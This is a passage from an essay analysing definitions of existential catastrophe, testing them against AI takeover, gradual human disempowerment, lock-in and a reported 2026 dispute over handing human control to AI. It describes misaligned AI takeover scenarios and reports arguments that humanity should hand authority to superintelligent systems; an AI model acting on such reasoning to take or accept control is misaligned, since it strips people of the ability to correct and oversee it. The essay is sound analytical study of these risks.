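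Greaves also considers objective probabilities, of the sort people use in ordinary descriptions of large-scale events. President Kennedy, for example, put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. In "Secret lock-in", the objective chance that the regime will last is close to 100% from the start, whether or not anybody knows it. But it is hard to say which kind of description should supply the chances, since biology, psychology and social science might all give different ones. Greaves leans slightly towards using evidence and imaging instead.

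Using evidence has its own problem with catastrophes that everyone already knows about. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and somebody applies the test in 2023. By then people's expectations already take the dictatorship into account, so supposing that it happened doesn't change them, and the dictatorship fails the test. Greaves suggests that we can still say it *was* an existential catastrophe, because it passes when we use the evidence people had before it happened.

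### What "potential" could mean

Most writers, including Bostrom and Ord, still define existential catastrophe in terms of lost potential. If potential is the value of the best future that remains possible, humanity loses potential when that future becomes impossible. Ord mentions this reading and another in an endnote, and leaves the choice between them to future work.

Greaves tests the idea that potential means the value of the best possible future with a case she calls "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch". A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1% chance that people will overthrow it. The best possible future is still possible, because people might overthrow the regime and then build that future. By this definition, the takeover would have destroyed none of our potential.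 Greaves concludes that the definition is wrong, since a small chance of escape is hardly enough to stop such a takeover from being an existential catastrophe.

Strictly speaking, perhaps no future ever becomes impossible. Even after extinction, Greaves says, a freak quantum fluctuation might put humanity back together atom by atom. We could count only realistic possibilities, but we would then have to ask how probable each future is, and she thinks that in that case we should take probabilities into account from the start. Carlsmith similarly says that a totalitarian regime could create a wonderful future if it wanted to, in the sense that somebody standing at a window could jump out. We learn little from knowing that an option is open if nobody is going to take it.

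Defining existential catastrophe by lost expected value accounts for the chance that people overthrow the regime. Suppose that the future had an expected value of 0.28 before the takeover, that it is worth nothing if the regime lasts, and that there is a 1% chance of overthrowing the regime and restoring the earlier prospects. The takeover reduces the expected value to 0.0028, a loss of 99%. Cotton-Barratt and Ord discuss a very similar case and add that if the hope of escape later disappears, humanity suffers a second existential catastrophe. The second destroys only about a hundredth as much value as the first, but it qualifies because the definition measures loss relative to the value that remained, and all of that is lost.

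Ord also suggested that our potential might be the expected value of the future if humanity followed the best possible policy. Greaves objects that many scenarios are catastrophic precisely because we don't expect humanity to follow that policy. For example, the best possible policy for a world under a permanent dictatorship would presumably include the dictator giving up power, so assuming that people will follow it ignores what makes the dictatorship a catastrophe.

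Another problem with describing potential as a set of possible futures is that some of those futures are terrible. In *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, a review of Ord's book, Maheshwari notes that the futures open to us include ones with genocide, war and many years of mass suffering. If extinction is bad because it removes possible futures, then removing these futures is part of what makes it bad. She suggests counting only the good futures, or saying that our positive potential is what matters. A definition based on expected value doesn't need this change, because terrible futures lower expected value and losing them would raise it.

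Greaves concludes that potential, properly understood, is the same as expected value, and that the official definition would be less confusing if it used the term "expected value". Her argument is convincing. A definition would be useless for deciding what to prevent if it implied that humanity loses no potential under a dictatorship with a 99% chance of being permanent, just because escape is still possible.

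But giving up the older notion also removes a distinction that some people want to keep. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* distinguishes an existential catastrophe from an outcome in which humanity keeps its potential but never uses it well. Suppose people gradually lose interest in moral questions but keep all their resources and freedoms, and the chance that they will use these well falls from 60% to 10%. If a well-used future is worth 1 and a badly used one 0.1, the expected value drops from 0.64 to 0.19, a loss of 70%. Humanity has lost no potential on the older reading, because the best possible future is still as good and as achievable as before. On Greaves's reading it has lost most of its potential, and persuading people to care about morality again would count as recovering from an existential catastrophe.

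This is also a problem for Ord's plan to secure our potential first and decide what to do with it later. If potential is expected value, securing it requires making it likely that later generations will decide well.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) still uses the older wording, defining existential risk from AI as the permanent destruction or drastic curtailment of our future potential. It treats extinction, irreversible collapse and disempowerment as separate endpoints that need not be measured on the same scale. Separating them helps in estimating how likely each one is, because different mechanisms might lead to each. It would not help someone decide which to prevent, because that requires some way to compare how bad they are.

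### If extinction would not be very bad

Greaves's test compares every event with extinction, so it only picks out terrible events if extinction would be terrible. She assumes it would be, but acknowledges that this is controversial. The assumption follows naturally from total utilitarianism. Person-affecting views have less clear implications. Roughly, they hold that an outcome can only be bad if it is bad for somebody. People who give much more weight to suffering than to happiness may not think that early extinction would be bad at all. Others think that humans harm animals so much that the world would be better without us.

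The formula gives strange results for people with such views. Suppose somebody thinks that painless extinction would reduce value by one unit and that a permanent dictatorship would reduce it by a hundred. If α is 50%, any event that reduces value by more than half a unit is an existential catastrophe, including events they consider minor compared with the dictatorship. If somebody thinks that extinction would be an improvement, the threshold becomes negative. Even an event that changes nothing then counts as an existential catastrophe, because a loss of zero exceeds the threshold.

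Greaves expects that people who don't think extinction would be very bad would still want a concept of existential catastrophe, since most of them would be horrified by a permanent totalitarian regime. They would need to measure it against something other than extinction, and the right benchmark depends on why they hold their view. Someone whose reason is the harm we do to animals could base the benchmark on the value of human lives alone. She leaves the other cases open. For someone who would not mind a painless extinction, preventing existential catastrophe might consist almost entirely of preventing a bad future.

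### Existential hope

Expected value can also rise suddenly. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases it an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the unexpected turn for the better near the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of such an event an "existential hope", just as the chance of an existential catastrophe is an existential risk. They think the origin of life on Earth was probably an existential eucatastrophe, because the planet's future may have become much more valuable once life existed there. Escaping the dictatorship with the narrow escape hatch would also be one. Greaves's definition requires an increase at least comparable to the future's existing expected value. Her possible future examples include settling space and developing friendly advanced AI.

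Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that some people are already trying to reduce existential risk by identifying and preventing specific threats, while others are trying to increase existential hope by steering us towards a world well prepared for whatever obstacles come. Greaves finds this division obscure. If the obstacles are further dangers of existential catastrophe, preparing for them is just another way to reduce existential risk.

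She offers a simple model to show how closely the two aims can be connected. In the model, a possible development would make the future much better, but even without it the future would be much better than extinction. If the chance of this development is not close to 0% or 100%, expected value would rise a great deal if it happened and fall a great deal if it didn't. The first outcome is an existential eucatastrophe and the second is an existential catastrophe, so anyone who makes the development more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope.

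The figures in this example are invented and do not come from Greaves. Let extinction be worth 0, a mediocre future 0.1 and a great future 1, and suppose humanity will get one of the last two. If each has a 50% chance, the expected value is 0.55. If humanity then gets the mediocre future, the value falls to 0.1, a loss of 0.45, or 82% of the expected value. The table shows the results for other probabilities.

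| Chance of the great future | Expected value now | Share lost by missing it | Expected value after securing it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 0.145 | 31% | 1, about 6.9 times as much |
| 50% | 0.55 | 82% | 1, about 1.8 times as much |
| 95% | 0.955 | 90% | 1, about 1.05 times as much |

Missing the great future leads to exactly the same mediocre world in every row. If α is 50%, this is an existential catastrophe when the great future had a 50% or 95% chance, but not when it had a 5% chance. The dividing line is a chance of one in nine, or about 11%. If α is 90%, missing the great future never qualifies, because the mediocre future is worth a tenth of the great one and the loss can't quite reach 90%. (The figure in the last row is really 89.5%.)

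Whether missing a great future is an existential catastrophe therefore depends on how likely that future was. Suppose two people agree about the value of every possible future and both work to make the great one more likely. The first thinks it has a 95% chance, and can describe the work as preventing an existential catastrophe. The second thinks it has a 5% chance, and would have to describe the same work as pursuing an existential eucatastrophe. Yet they should agree about how much the work is worth, because each percentage point they add to the chance of the great future raises expected value by 0.009, whatever the chance was to begin with.

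Whether missing a great future counts as an existential catastrophe also depends on how much the mediocre future is worth. In the online discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, one reader objected that a very valuable but unlikely future can make up most of the expected value, and doubted that losing it would be a catastrophe. The reply was that Bostrom seems to have exactly this kind of loss in mind. Our chance of settling the galaxy may be small, but it accounts for much of the future's expected value, so an event that prevented it would be a catastrophe even if billions of people went on to live good lives. In the example above, if the mediocre future is worth 0.001 instead of 0.1, missing the great future destroys 98% of expected value even if its chance was only 5%. MacAskill puts a common-sense utopia near the bottom of his scale, and someone who agrees with him could regard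 settling for it as an existential catastrophe even if they thought anything better was unlikely.

The risk of extinction has the opposite effect. Suppose humanity has a 50% chance of dying out. If it survives, the great future, worth 1, again has a 5% chance, and the mediocre future, worth 0.1, has the remaining 95%. The expected value is 0.0725. An event that guaranteed the mediocre future would raise this to 0.1 because it would remove the risk of extinction, even though it would permanently rule out the great future. If there were no risk of extinction and the great future had a 50% chance, the same event would destroy 82% of expected value.

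### Things that never happen

Greaves gives another reason why the two aims can differ. It is natural, though not compulsory, to think of a catastrophe as an event, and never achieving something doesn't seem to be an event. Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, and it might be an existential eucatastrophe. But if humanity never settles another planet, there need not be a moment when that failure occurs. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make the same point about a planet where life might have arisen but didn't. They find it more natural to say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

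Bostrom's definition compares humanity with the best it could have achieved, so as Cotton-Barratt and Ord read it, failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe. Greaves's definition counts that failure as a catastrophe only if an event caused it. She allows that an event could be an existential catastrophe if it made humanity much less likely ever to settle space. A law that permanently banned space travel might qualify, but if each generation merely chose to do other things, there might be no event to identify as the catastrophe.

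Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes Ord as taking a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" and objects that this overlooks harms that build up slowly. She argues that many smaller disruptions from AI could weaken political and economic institutions until a fairly modest shock caused an irreversible collapse. However, Ord does not require the damage to be sudden. Convergence Analysis quotes him as saying that if our actions now all but guarantee a climate disaster for later generations, then now could be the time of the existential catastrophe.

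The version of Greaves's test that uses objective chances could handle some of these gradual losses, because it compares expected value at two times without identifying an event in between. Suppose a civilisation becomes steadily more complacent and permanently loses 10% of its remaining expected value every decade. No single decade's loss comes close to a 50% threshold, but after seventy years the total loss is 52%. By this version of the test, an existential catastrophe has occurred during those seventy years, although it can't be assigned to any one decade.

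## AI takeover, loss of human control and lock-in as test cases

Total extinction, the zero point on Forethought's scale, means the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth. MacAskill distinguishes it from human extinction, which means the end of the human lineage, including any species descended from us and any uploads (human minds running on computers).

The table applies both tests and Bostrom's, Ord's and Greaves's definitions of existential catastrophe to eight cases. Bostrom and Ord share a column because they would mostly agree about these cases. Greaves's test again starts from a future worth 0.28, so an event counts if it permanently lowers that value below 0.14 (a 50% threshold) or 0.028 (a 90% threshold).

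| Case | Human extinction? | Total extinction? | Catastrophe for Bostrom or Ord? | Catastrophe for Greaves? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A pandemic kills all humans, but other species survive | Yes | Only if intelligence never evolves again | Yes | Yes, unless a new civilisation would probably do well |
| AI without experiences replaces humans | Yes | No, unless survivors must be sentient | Yes, if value requires experience | Yes, if value requires experience |
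| Flourishing conscious AI replaces humans | Yes | No | No | No |
| AI takes over permanently and keeps humans comfortable | No | No | Usually | Depends on what the AI does with its power |
| Humans gradually and permanently lose influence | Perhaps eventually | No | Usually | Depends on what replaces human influence |
| A small group seizes permanent power | No | No | Depends on the rulers | Depends on the rulers |
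| A pleasant society lasts, but far below what was possible | No | No | Depends on how much more a bigger future is worth | Depends on the same thing |
| A permanent future has more suffering than good | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The four tests don't give the same result unconditionally in any of these cases. The two extinction tests require only counting survivors, once people agree on whom to include. The other two mostly require judging how valuable the survivors' future would be.

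### When no humans are left

Read literally, the definition implies that the pandemic causes total extinction on the day the last person dies, even if gorillas evolve technologically capable intelligence fifty million years later. In an online discussion, Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), MacAskill avoids this by asking whether an event is a point of no return, after which technologically capable intelligence never evolves again and all life on Earth dies off within a billion years or so.

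People disagree about how likely that is. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen suggested in the same discussion that evolution may seldom produce a technological culture like ours. If so, an engineered pandemic might be the main way for intelligent life from Earth to end. Greenblatt is more optimistic. In a comment on *Announcing*, the post that launched an EA Forum debate in March 2025, he guessed that other primates would probably develop an intelligent civilisation within 10 to 100 million years.

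For Greaves's test, suppose there is a 60% chance that another species builds a civilisation as valuable as ours would have been. The pandemic then lowers expected value from 0.28 to about 0.17, a loss of 40%, which is too small to count at either threshold. But her formula compares each event with the extinction of "humanity". If that means human extinction, the pandemic destroys all the value that extinction would destroy, so it counts however good the gorillas' prospects are. Using total extinction as the benchmark avoids this, but then the death of every human might not be an existential catastrophe.

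The two cases in which AI replaces us could look identical from outside, with people gone and machines pursuing their own projects. If survivors only have to be intelligent, neither case counts as total extinction. Toby Tremlett, who ran the online discussion, thought that a world with many non-conscious AI systems and no humans was one of the key extinction scenarios. Like Greaves, he thought the definition should probably mention sentience. Greg Colbourn, a donor who campaigns for a moratorium on AI development, doubted that AI successors would count as life or matter morally.

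Definitions based on value separate the two cases without this amendment. If only experiences have value, the unfeeling machines reduce the value of the future to 0. If the conscious machines live as well as we would have, it stays at 0.28. Killing about eight billion people barely changes the total, because the scale covers everything that might happen over billions of years. The forum debate's rules also accepted a similar result. A future in which conscious AIs had killed all humans but were living good lives did not count as extinction, and *Announcing* treats this as "a feature not a bug".

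Some people would even welcome being replaced. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, quotes an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis in which humans are only "an intermediary step" towards machines, though Teslo doubts that this view is common. Most people would presumably call the murder of everyone alive a catastrophe whatever came afterwards. They could still accept the definitions, since a monstrous crime need not be an existential catastrophe, but they could not then use "existential catastrophe" as a name for everything that humanity most needs to prevent. Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines either, so people who took this risk could not know which of the two cases they were bringing about.

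### Losing control without dying

If AIs take over permanently and keep people comfortable, neither kind of extinction has happened. Bostrom and Ord would usually count this as an existential catastrophe because humanity can no longer fulfill most of its potential. But Ord counts any moral agents we create as part of humanity, so a takeover by AIs that are moral agents is more like a coup, in which one part of humanity takes power from another. A definition that counts every permanent AI takeover as an existential catastrophe needs to refer to human beings in particular.

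Greaves's test does not depend on who is in charge. If the AIs do nothing worthwhile with the galaxies, the future's value falls to nearly 0 and the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe at either threshold. If they use the galaxies well enough for the future to be worth 0.2, the loss is only 29% and the takeover does not count.

People could also lose control without any takeover, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because these systems cannot run without people. Voting and consumer choice give people some deliberate control, but much of their influence comes from being needed. In the US, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, so the economy consists largely of people making things for other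 people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Ideologies tend to disappear if they ruin the communities that hold them.

Suppose AI can do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply. Firms that keep close human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and countries that keep people in charge of their armies and administration fall behind their rivals. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, and so does people's power as consumers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to please its citizens, as is already true in some countries funded by oil revenue. If it also has automated security forces, protesters can no longer hope that the police will change sides.

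Kulveit and colleagues think that these losses would reinforce one another. For example, people might use the state to redistribute the profits from AI, but they would then depend on the state just when it stopped depending on them. Making every AI system do what its owner wants would not be enough either, because each system could follow its instructions while society as a whole moved further from what people want. This could happen without anyone intending it or any AI seeking power.

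At worst, people could no longer compete with AIs for land, energy and raw materials, and might be unable to meet their basic needs even during an economic boom. Kulveit and colleagues call this absolute disempowerment and think it could plausibly lead to human extinction. Even somebody who cares only about human survival therefore has a reason to call the process existential.

They also describe relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than they are now, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but almost all economic activity serves purposes other than human ones. Citing Ord, they call this "an enormous loss of human potential" because humanity could no longer direct resources towards its chosen ends.

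This argument is weaker as it stands, because losing the power to direct resources reduces the value of the future only if people would have used them better than the AIs do. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy devoted to vast calculations with goals that are irrelevant to humans, which sounds like a waste. But if those calculations were the thoughts of happy minds, the outcome might be as good as the one with flourishing successors. When they discuss culture, they accept that relative disempowerment is "not obviously bad in and of itself". They compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures are in some ways more vibrant than ever but have little influence in the states around them. They worry that people in this position could not stop the culture around them from becoming harmful.

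The mechanism is also open to dispute. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), such scenarios assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. Mass unemployment or a political backlash might instead lead people to slow AI down while they still had the power to do so. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that a country that held back would lose ground to countries that didn't. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, and think the limits would need international coordination to succeed.

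### Permanent rulers and pleasant traps

Loss of control is existential only if it lasts. Lock-in is an event after which some feature of the world, such as who rules or by what values, is very unlikely ever to change. In the discussion Tremlett hosted, MacAskill mentioned two ways this could happen. Advanced AI could enforce a set of institutions indefinitely, and perhaps keep their rulers alive. Or star systems might be much easier to defend than to attack, so whoever settled them first could keep them. He thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said much depends on what counts as lock-in.

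Suppose a small group of people uses AI to seize permanent power. Humans still control the future, but almost all of them have lost any say in it. An ordinary citizen might not notice much difference from rule by AI. Whether the seizure is an existential catastrophe depends on what the group does next. It does not meet Greaves's test at either threshold if generous rulers leave the future worth 0.2, but it meets the test at both if cruel rulers leave it worth 0.01. If nobody can tell in advance which kind they will be and both are equally likely, the expected value falls to 0.105, a loss of 62.5%. The seizure then counts as an existential catastrophe at the 50% threshold, even though the rulers may turn out to be generous.

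Lock-in can also be mild. Suppose humanity irrevocably agrees to settle for a future that MacAskill calls Common-sense Eutopia, in which a very large population lives extremely well. People can do almost anything they like without harming others. They understand science completely, there is no more war, and the Earth is a natural paradise. But their society never leaves the solar system, and it ends with the Sun in about five billion years.

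MacAskill puts the number of stars that civilisation could affect at about 10²². If value is proportional to resources, Common-sense Eutopia captures less than one part in 10²² of what was possible. A gamble with one chance in 10²² of ideal societies around all those stars, and otherwise near-term extinction, would then be better than Common-sense Eutopia. MacAskill says this "seems wild", and he also objects to gambles with larger probabilities. He thinks it would be problematic to give up a certain Eutopia for a 10% chance of one twenty times the size and a 90% chance of extinction, even though that gamble is worth twice as much if value is proportional to size.

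If value instead has an upper limit, Common-sense Eutopia could be nearly as good as any future. If it is worth 0.9, the agreement would more than triple the expected value from 0.28 and would be an existential eucatastrophe. But if value is proportional to resources, even a one-in-a-million chance of ideal societies around all the stars would make the expected value at least 10¹⁶ times that of Common-sense Eutopia, and the same agreement would be an existential catastrophe. Whether it is a catastrophe under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions would also depend on how value scales, since the agreement gives up very little of humanity's potential in the first case and almost all of it in the second.

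MacAskill was less settled in the discussion than in Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), which puts even common-sense utopias far below what is possible. He said that views on which extra resources matter less and less are also really problematic, and that he had no positive view he was excited about. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, thought it would be very odd if creating people were great up to a trillion and worthless after that. As a less arbitrary limit, another participant suggested that many nearly identical lives might add less value than lives that differ. Lukas Gloor liked Common-sense Eutopia because it provides continuity for people who already exist, many of whom have no use for other galaxies.

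### Futures worse than extinction

A permanent future with more suffering than good does not count as extinction under either test, since intelligent life continues and people may well be alive. If that future is worth −0.5, the loss from 0.28 is 0.78, about 2.8 times the loss from total extinction. Bostrom, Ord and Greaves would all count it as an existential catastrophe, but their definitions give it the same label as extinction. Someone who only tried to reduce the total probability of existential catastrophe would treat a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk of either as equally important, although reducing the risk of the miserable future is worth about 2.8 times as much.

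Greenblatt ranked outcomes in a comment on *Announcing* and called the ranking his current overall guess. His order does not follow any of the usual ideas of survival. The table lists the outcomes from best to worst, with added columns showing who survives.

| Outcome, from best to worst | Are humans alive? | Does intelligent life from Earth continue? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fairly enlightened human society shares his moral outlook and spreads power widely | Yes | Yes |
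| Humans keep control, about as democratically as now | Yes | Yes |
| A human dictator rules | Yes | Yes |
| Humans die out, but other primates survive | No | It probably evolves again |
| Earth is wiped out completely | No | No |
| Misaligned AI takes over | Often | Yes, at least as AI |
| Earth is wiped out, and no aliens exist to use the resources | No | No |
| Suffering occurs on a vast scale | Varies | Varies |

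Greenblatt ranks a misaligned takeover as worse than the complete destruction of life on Earth, even though he thinks most takeovers would leave some people alive. In his example, the AIs' own aims have about no value, but they keep most humans alive, partly because they are slightly kind. If life on Earth had ended earlier, there might have been about a 50% chance that aliens would colonise most of the same region of space, and their preferences might be much closer to ours than the AIs' are. The takeover would prevent that colonisation, so it could be worse than extinction even if nobody were tortured or killed.

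Forethought's scale can represent this because it measures the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the universe. Suppose there was a 50% chance that aliens would otherwise use the galaxies for a future worth 0.2. If AIs took the galaxies first and did nothing worthwhile with them, the expected loss would be 0.1, so the takeover would be worth −0.1, while total extinction would still be worth 0.

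The ranking depends heavily on what aliens would be like, which nobody knows. AIs that learned from human writing might share more of our values than aliens would, which would move misaligned takeover up the list. But even as a guess, the ranking shows why Greenblatt had trouble with the debate's wording. He asked which line counted as extinction. If extinction means that no humans are left, then preventing it can make the future worse by his ranking, for example by replacing a world where humans die out but other primates survive with one where misaligned AIs rule over living people.

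### Is losing control bad in itself?

Suppose the AIs in charge are wise and kind, and do with the galaxies exactly what humanity would have chosen after long reflection. On one view, nothing important has been lost, since control matters only because whoever has it might use it badly.

The view that control is only a means to good outcomes can account for most fears about disempowerment. If people cannot take control back, they cannot correct the AIs' mistakes, including mistakes about what people value. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in an economy they can neither understand nor influence to cattle on an industrial farm, and part of what is wrong with the cattle's position is that their owners' aims conflict with their welfare. Someone who holds this view can therefore oppose almost any real takeover, because nobody knows how to guarantee that the AIs will be wise and kind.

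Other people think something is lost even if the AIs never make a mistake. Teslo describes humans in such a world as "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide, and thinks this world is closer to a dystopia than to the utopia its supporters promise. A woman whose parents chose her job, friends and home might be happier than if she had chosen them herself, but she could still complain that it was not her own life.

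Hardly any individual controls the world's direction now. A single vote in a large country almost never decides anything, and many people cannot vote. But people acting together can remove a government, end a war or change their minds about slavery, and later generations can undo what earlier ones did. Under permanent AI rule, they could do these things only if the AIs allowed it.

Even if losing this ability is bad in itself, it may not be bad enough to be an existential catastrophe. Suppose that, apart from the loss of control, a future under AI rule would be worth 0.28, the same as the expected value beforehand. With a threshold of 50%, the loss of control would be an existential catastrophe only if it lowered the future's value by more than 0.14. Control would have to account for over half of the future's expected value, or over nine tenths with a threshold of 90%.

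Few people who see self-government as one good among others, such as happiness, friendship and knowledge, would go that far. They might if they think the other goods depend on it, for example because a civilisation's achievements are worth much less when somebody else directs them. They could also object to a takeover because ruling people without their consent is wrong however well things turn out. That objection is serious, but a definition based on the value of the future does not account for it. The usual practice of listing permanent disempowerment among existential catastrophes therefore rests mainly on an expectation that AIs would use their power badly.

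### The 2026 dispute over handing over control

People might also give up control on purpose. In November 2026 this possibility set off a public argument between leading AI companies. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will safely hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Supporters argue that if self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive less, and that likewise, if AI can prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing it control may be irrational or even unethical. Mills also cited an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over". Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make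 worse decisions.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. In the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Castro also reported that Amodei responded on the day the Axios article appeared, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. Amodei distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He argued that even if an autocracy made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

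Observers disagreed about how to read his answer. Mowshowitz (*Being Against Handoverism*, 2026) found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (*Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, 2026) thought readers could still reasonably infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders had been much more explicit. Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

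In the comparison with self-driving cars, control is a means to good results, while in Amodei's reply, self-determination is worth keeping even when it is inefficient. The blogger Scott Alexander has defended a handover in which people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned, then let it arrange the world as it sees fit. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that the AI is fully aligned, and when most of humanity would get to consent.

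Under Greaves's test, whether a handover to AI is an existential catastrophe depends on how likely the AI is to be good. Suppose that the handover is permanent, and that the future will be worth 0.7 if the AI is as good as people hoped and 0 if it isn't. The handover then raises expected value above the usual 0.28 if the chance of a good AI is above 40%. At 80% or more, it at least doubles expected value, which makes it an existential eucatastrophe. Below 20%, it is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is a 50% loss of expected value, and below 4% it is one even if the threshold is a 90% loss. Two people who disagree only about how far to trust the AI could therefore disagree about whether the same handover is a catastrophe or a eucatastrophe. The calculation leaves out whether anybody consented to the handover.

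On 30 November the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The first of his four proposed guardrails is that AI does what people want, and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

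Burnham's condition that people can step in fits the definitions well, because a handover that people can reverse is not a permanent loss. Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is harder to maintain because, on Kulveit and colleagues' account, people lose control by delegating one task after another, each for a good reason. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, similarly fears that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more.

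This could happen even if every company opposed it. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will take over the running of society. He said people agree because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Mowshowitz says that, apart from not building superintelligent AI, every plan he knows of for avoiding a handover is at least as doomed as a handover. A legal right to step in would not be enough, because a government could hardly ever use it if switching off the country's AI systems meant closing hospitals and cutting off the food supply.

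## A model that separates Surviving from Flourishing

MacAskill and Trammell's model sorts futures by their value, regardless of who is alive or in charge in them. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), the Forethought supplement that introduced the scale from 0 to 1, sets out the model. In it, the expected value of the future is roughly the probability that we Survive multiplied by the value of the future if we do. "Surviving" and "Flourishing" are capitalized because they have technical meanings here, which sometimes differ sharply from the ordinary ones.

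### From expected value to S × F

The derivation first divides an action's value into the value of its effects before 2100 and the value of its effects afterwards. According to longtermism, the best available action is close to the best for the period after 2100, so MacAskill and Trammell consider only that period.

How valuable that period is depends partly on whether we survive this century. Suppose for now that surviving means that nothing has happened by 2100 to lock in a future worth 0. Then

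expected value = (chance of surviving × average value if we survive) + (chance of not surviving × average value if we don't)

The average value if we don't survive is 0 by definition, so the second half of the sum disappears.

A civilisation that survives this century could still come to an end in the next. MacAskill and Trammell therefore divide the surviving futures into those that last for a very long time, such as a billion years, and those that don't. If almost all possible value lies in the distant future, as longtermists think, a civilisation that ends after a few more centuries achieves almost nothing by comparison. Ignoring these short futures leaves three factors:

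expected value ≈ chance of surviving this century × chance of surviving afterwards × average value if we survive both periods

The last step is to remove the middle factor, which is the chance of surviving after this century, given that we survive it. MacAskill and Trammell assume that we can't affect this chance, though they admit that this isn't strictly true. If we couldn't affect it, the middle factor would be the same for every action, and removing it wouldn't change which action is best. For example, if the three factors are 80%, 50% and 0.2, the expected value is 0.08, or 0.16 without the middle factor. The value of every other option doubles too, so their order stays the same.

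The first factor is Surviving, or S, and the last is Flourishing, or F. The model is then

expected value ≈ S × F

In the earlier example where the future was worth 0.28, S is 0.7 and F is 0.4.

### Replacing zero with nearly zero

The drawback of drawing the line at exactly 0 is that almost all current longtermist work would arguably count as work on Flourishing. Even if an AI takeover left a future worth a millionth of the best feasible one, humanity would count as having survived.

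MacAskill and Trammell therefore replace "survival" with "survival*". We survive* if nothing has happened to "essentially guarantee" a future worth between −0.001 and 0.001 on their scale. S is the chance of survival* this century. A future in which we don't Survive may now be worth slightly more or less than 0, but they still leave it out of the sum because its value is so small.

MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, gives two examples of not Surviving: a biological catastrophe that causes extinction, and a valueless superintelligence that takes control without killing everyone. He and Trammell think survival* is a natural way to make "no existential catastrophe" precise, given how people use the term.

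The definition has no numerical threshold for "essentially guarantee". The dictatorship with a narrow escape hatch has a 99% chance of lasting, but the small chance of escape gives the future an expected value of 0.0028, nearly three times the cut-off. Whether humanity has Survived the takeover depends on whether a 99% chance counts as an essential guarantee.

MacAskill and Trammell admit that the definition can be unintuitive, because some AI takeovers and human coups count as failures to Survive while others only reduce F. In a footnote, they explain that they considered dividing futures by whether humans are in control, but found that boundary very blurry. A future outside human control might also be worth a good deal, so the second half of the original sum would not disappear. They want some people to work on making such futures better, for example by choosing an AI's values so that it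 would still produce a good future if it took over.

### Dystopias that count as Surviving

A permanent dystopia could be worth 5% of the best feasible future. For example, a cruel empire might settle millions of galaxies and do some good with a few of them. Bostrom would call this an existential catastrophe, since humanity would have permanently lost 95% of what it could have achieved. In MacAskill and Trammell's model, humanity would have Survived, because 0.05 is fifty times the cut-off, and preventing the empire would count as work on Flourishing.

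Greaves's test gives a less definite answer. If the future's expected value was 0.28 beforehand, the empire destroys 82% of it, so the empire is an existential catastrophe at a threshold of 50% but not at 90%.

People who use Bostrom's term disagree about how bad a "drastic" loss has to be. *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, describes it as one that makes the future roughly as bad as extinction would, which fits a low cut-off fairly well. But a reader who replied to the summary counted any lock-in that leaves the future less than 10% as good as it would otherwise have been. If the future would otherwise have been worth 0.28, that puts the cut-off at 0.028, which is 28 times the model's 0.001. The model's cut-off may therefore match how some people use the term, but it probably doesn't match how people in general use it.

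The model can also count a wonderful future as a failure to Survive. Suppose humanity irrevocably agrees this century to settle for Common-sense Eutopia, the society that never leaves the solar system. Everyone lives extremely well, but if value is proportional to resources, this future is far below the cut-off, so humanity has not Survived. The model does count humanity as having Survived under the cruel empire.

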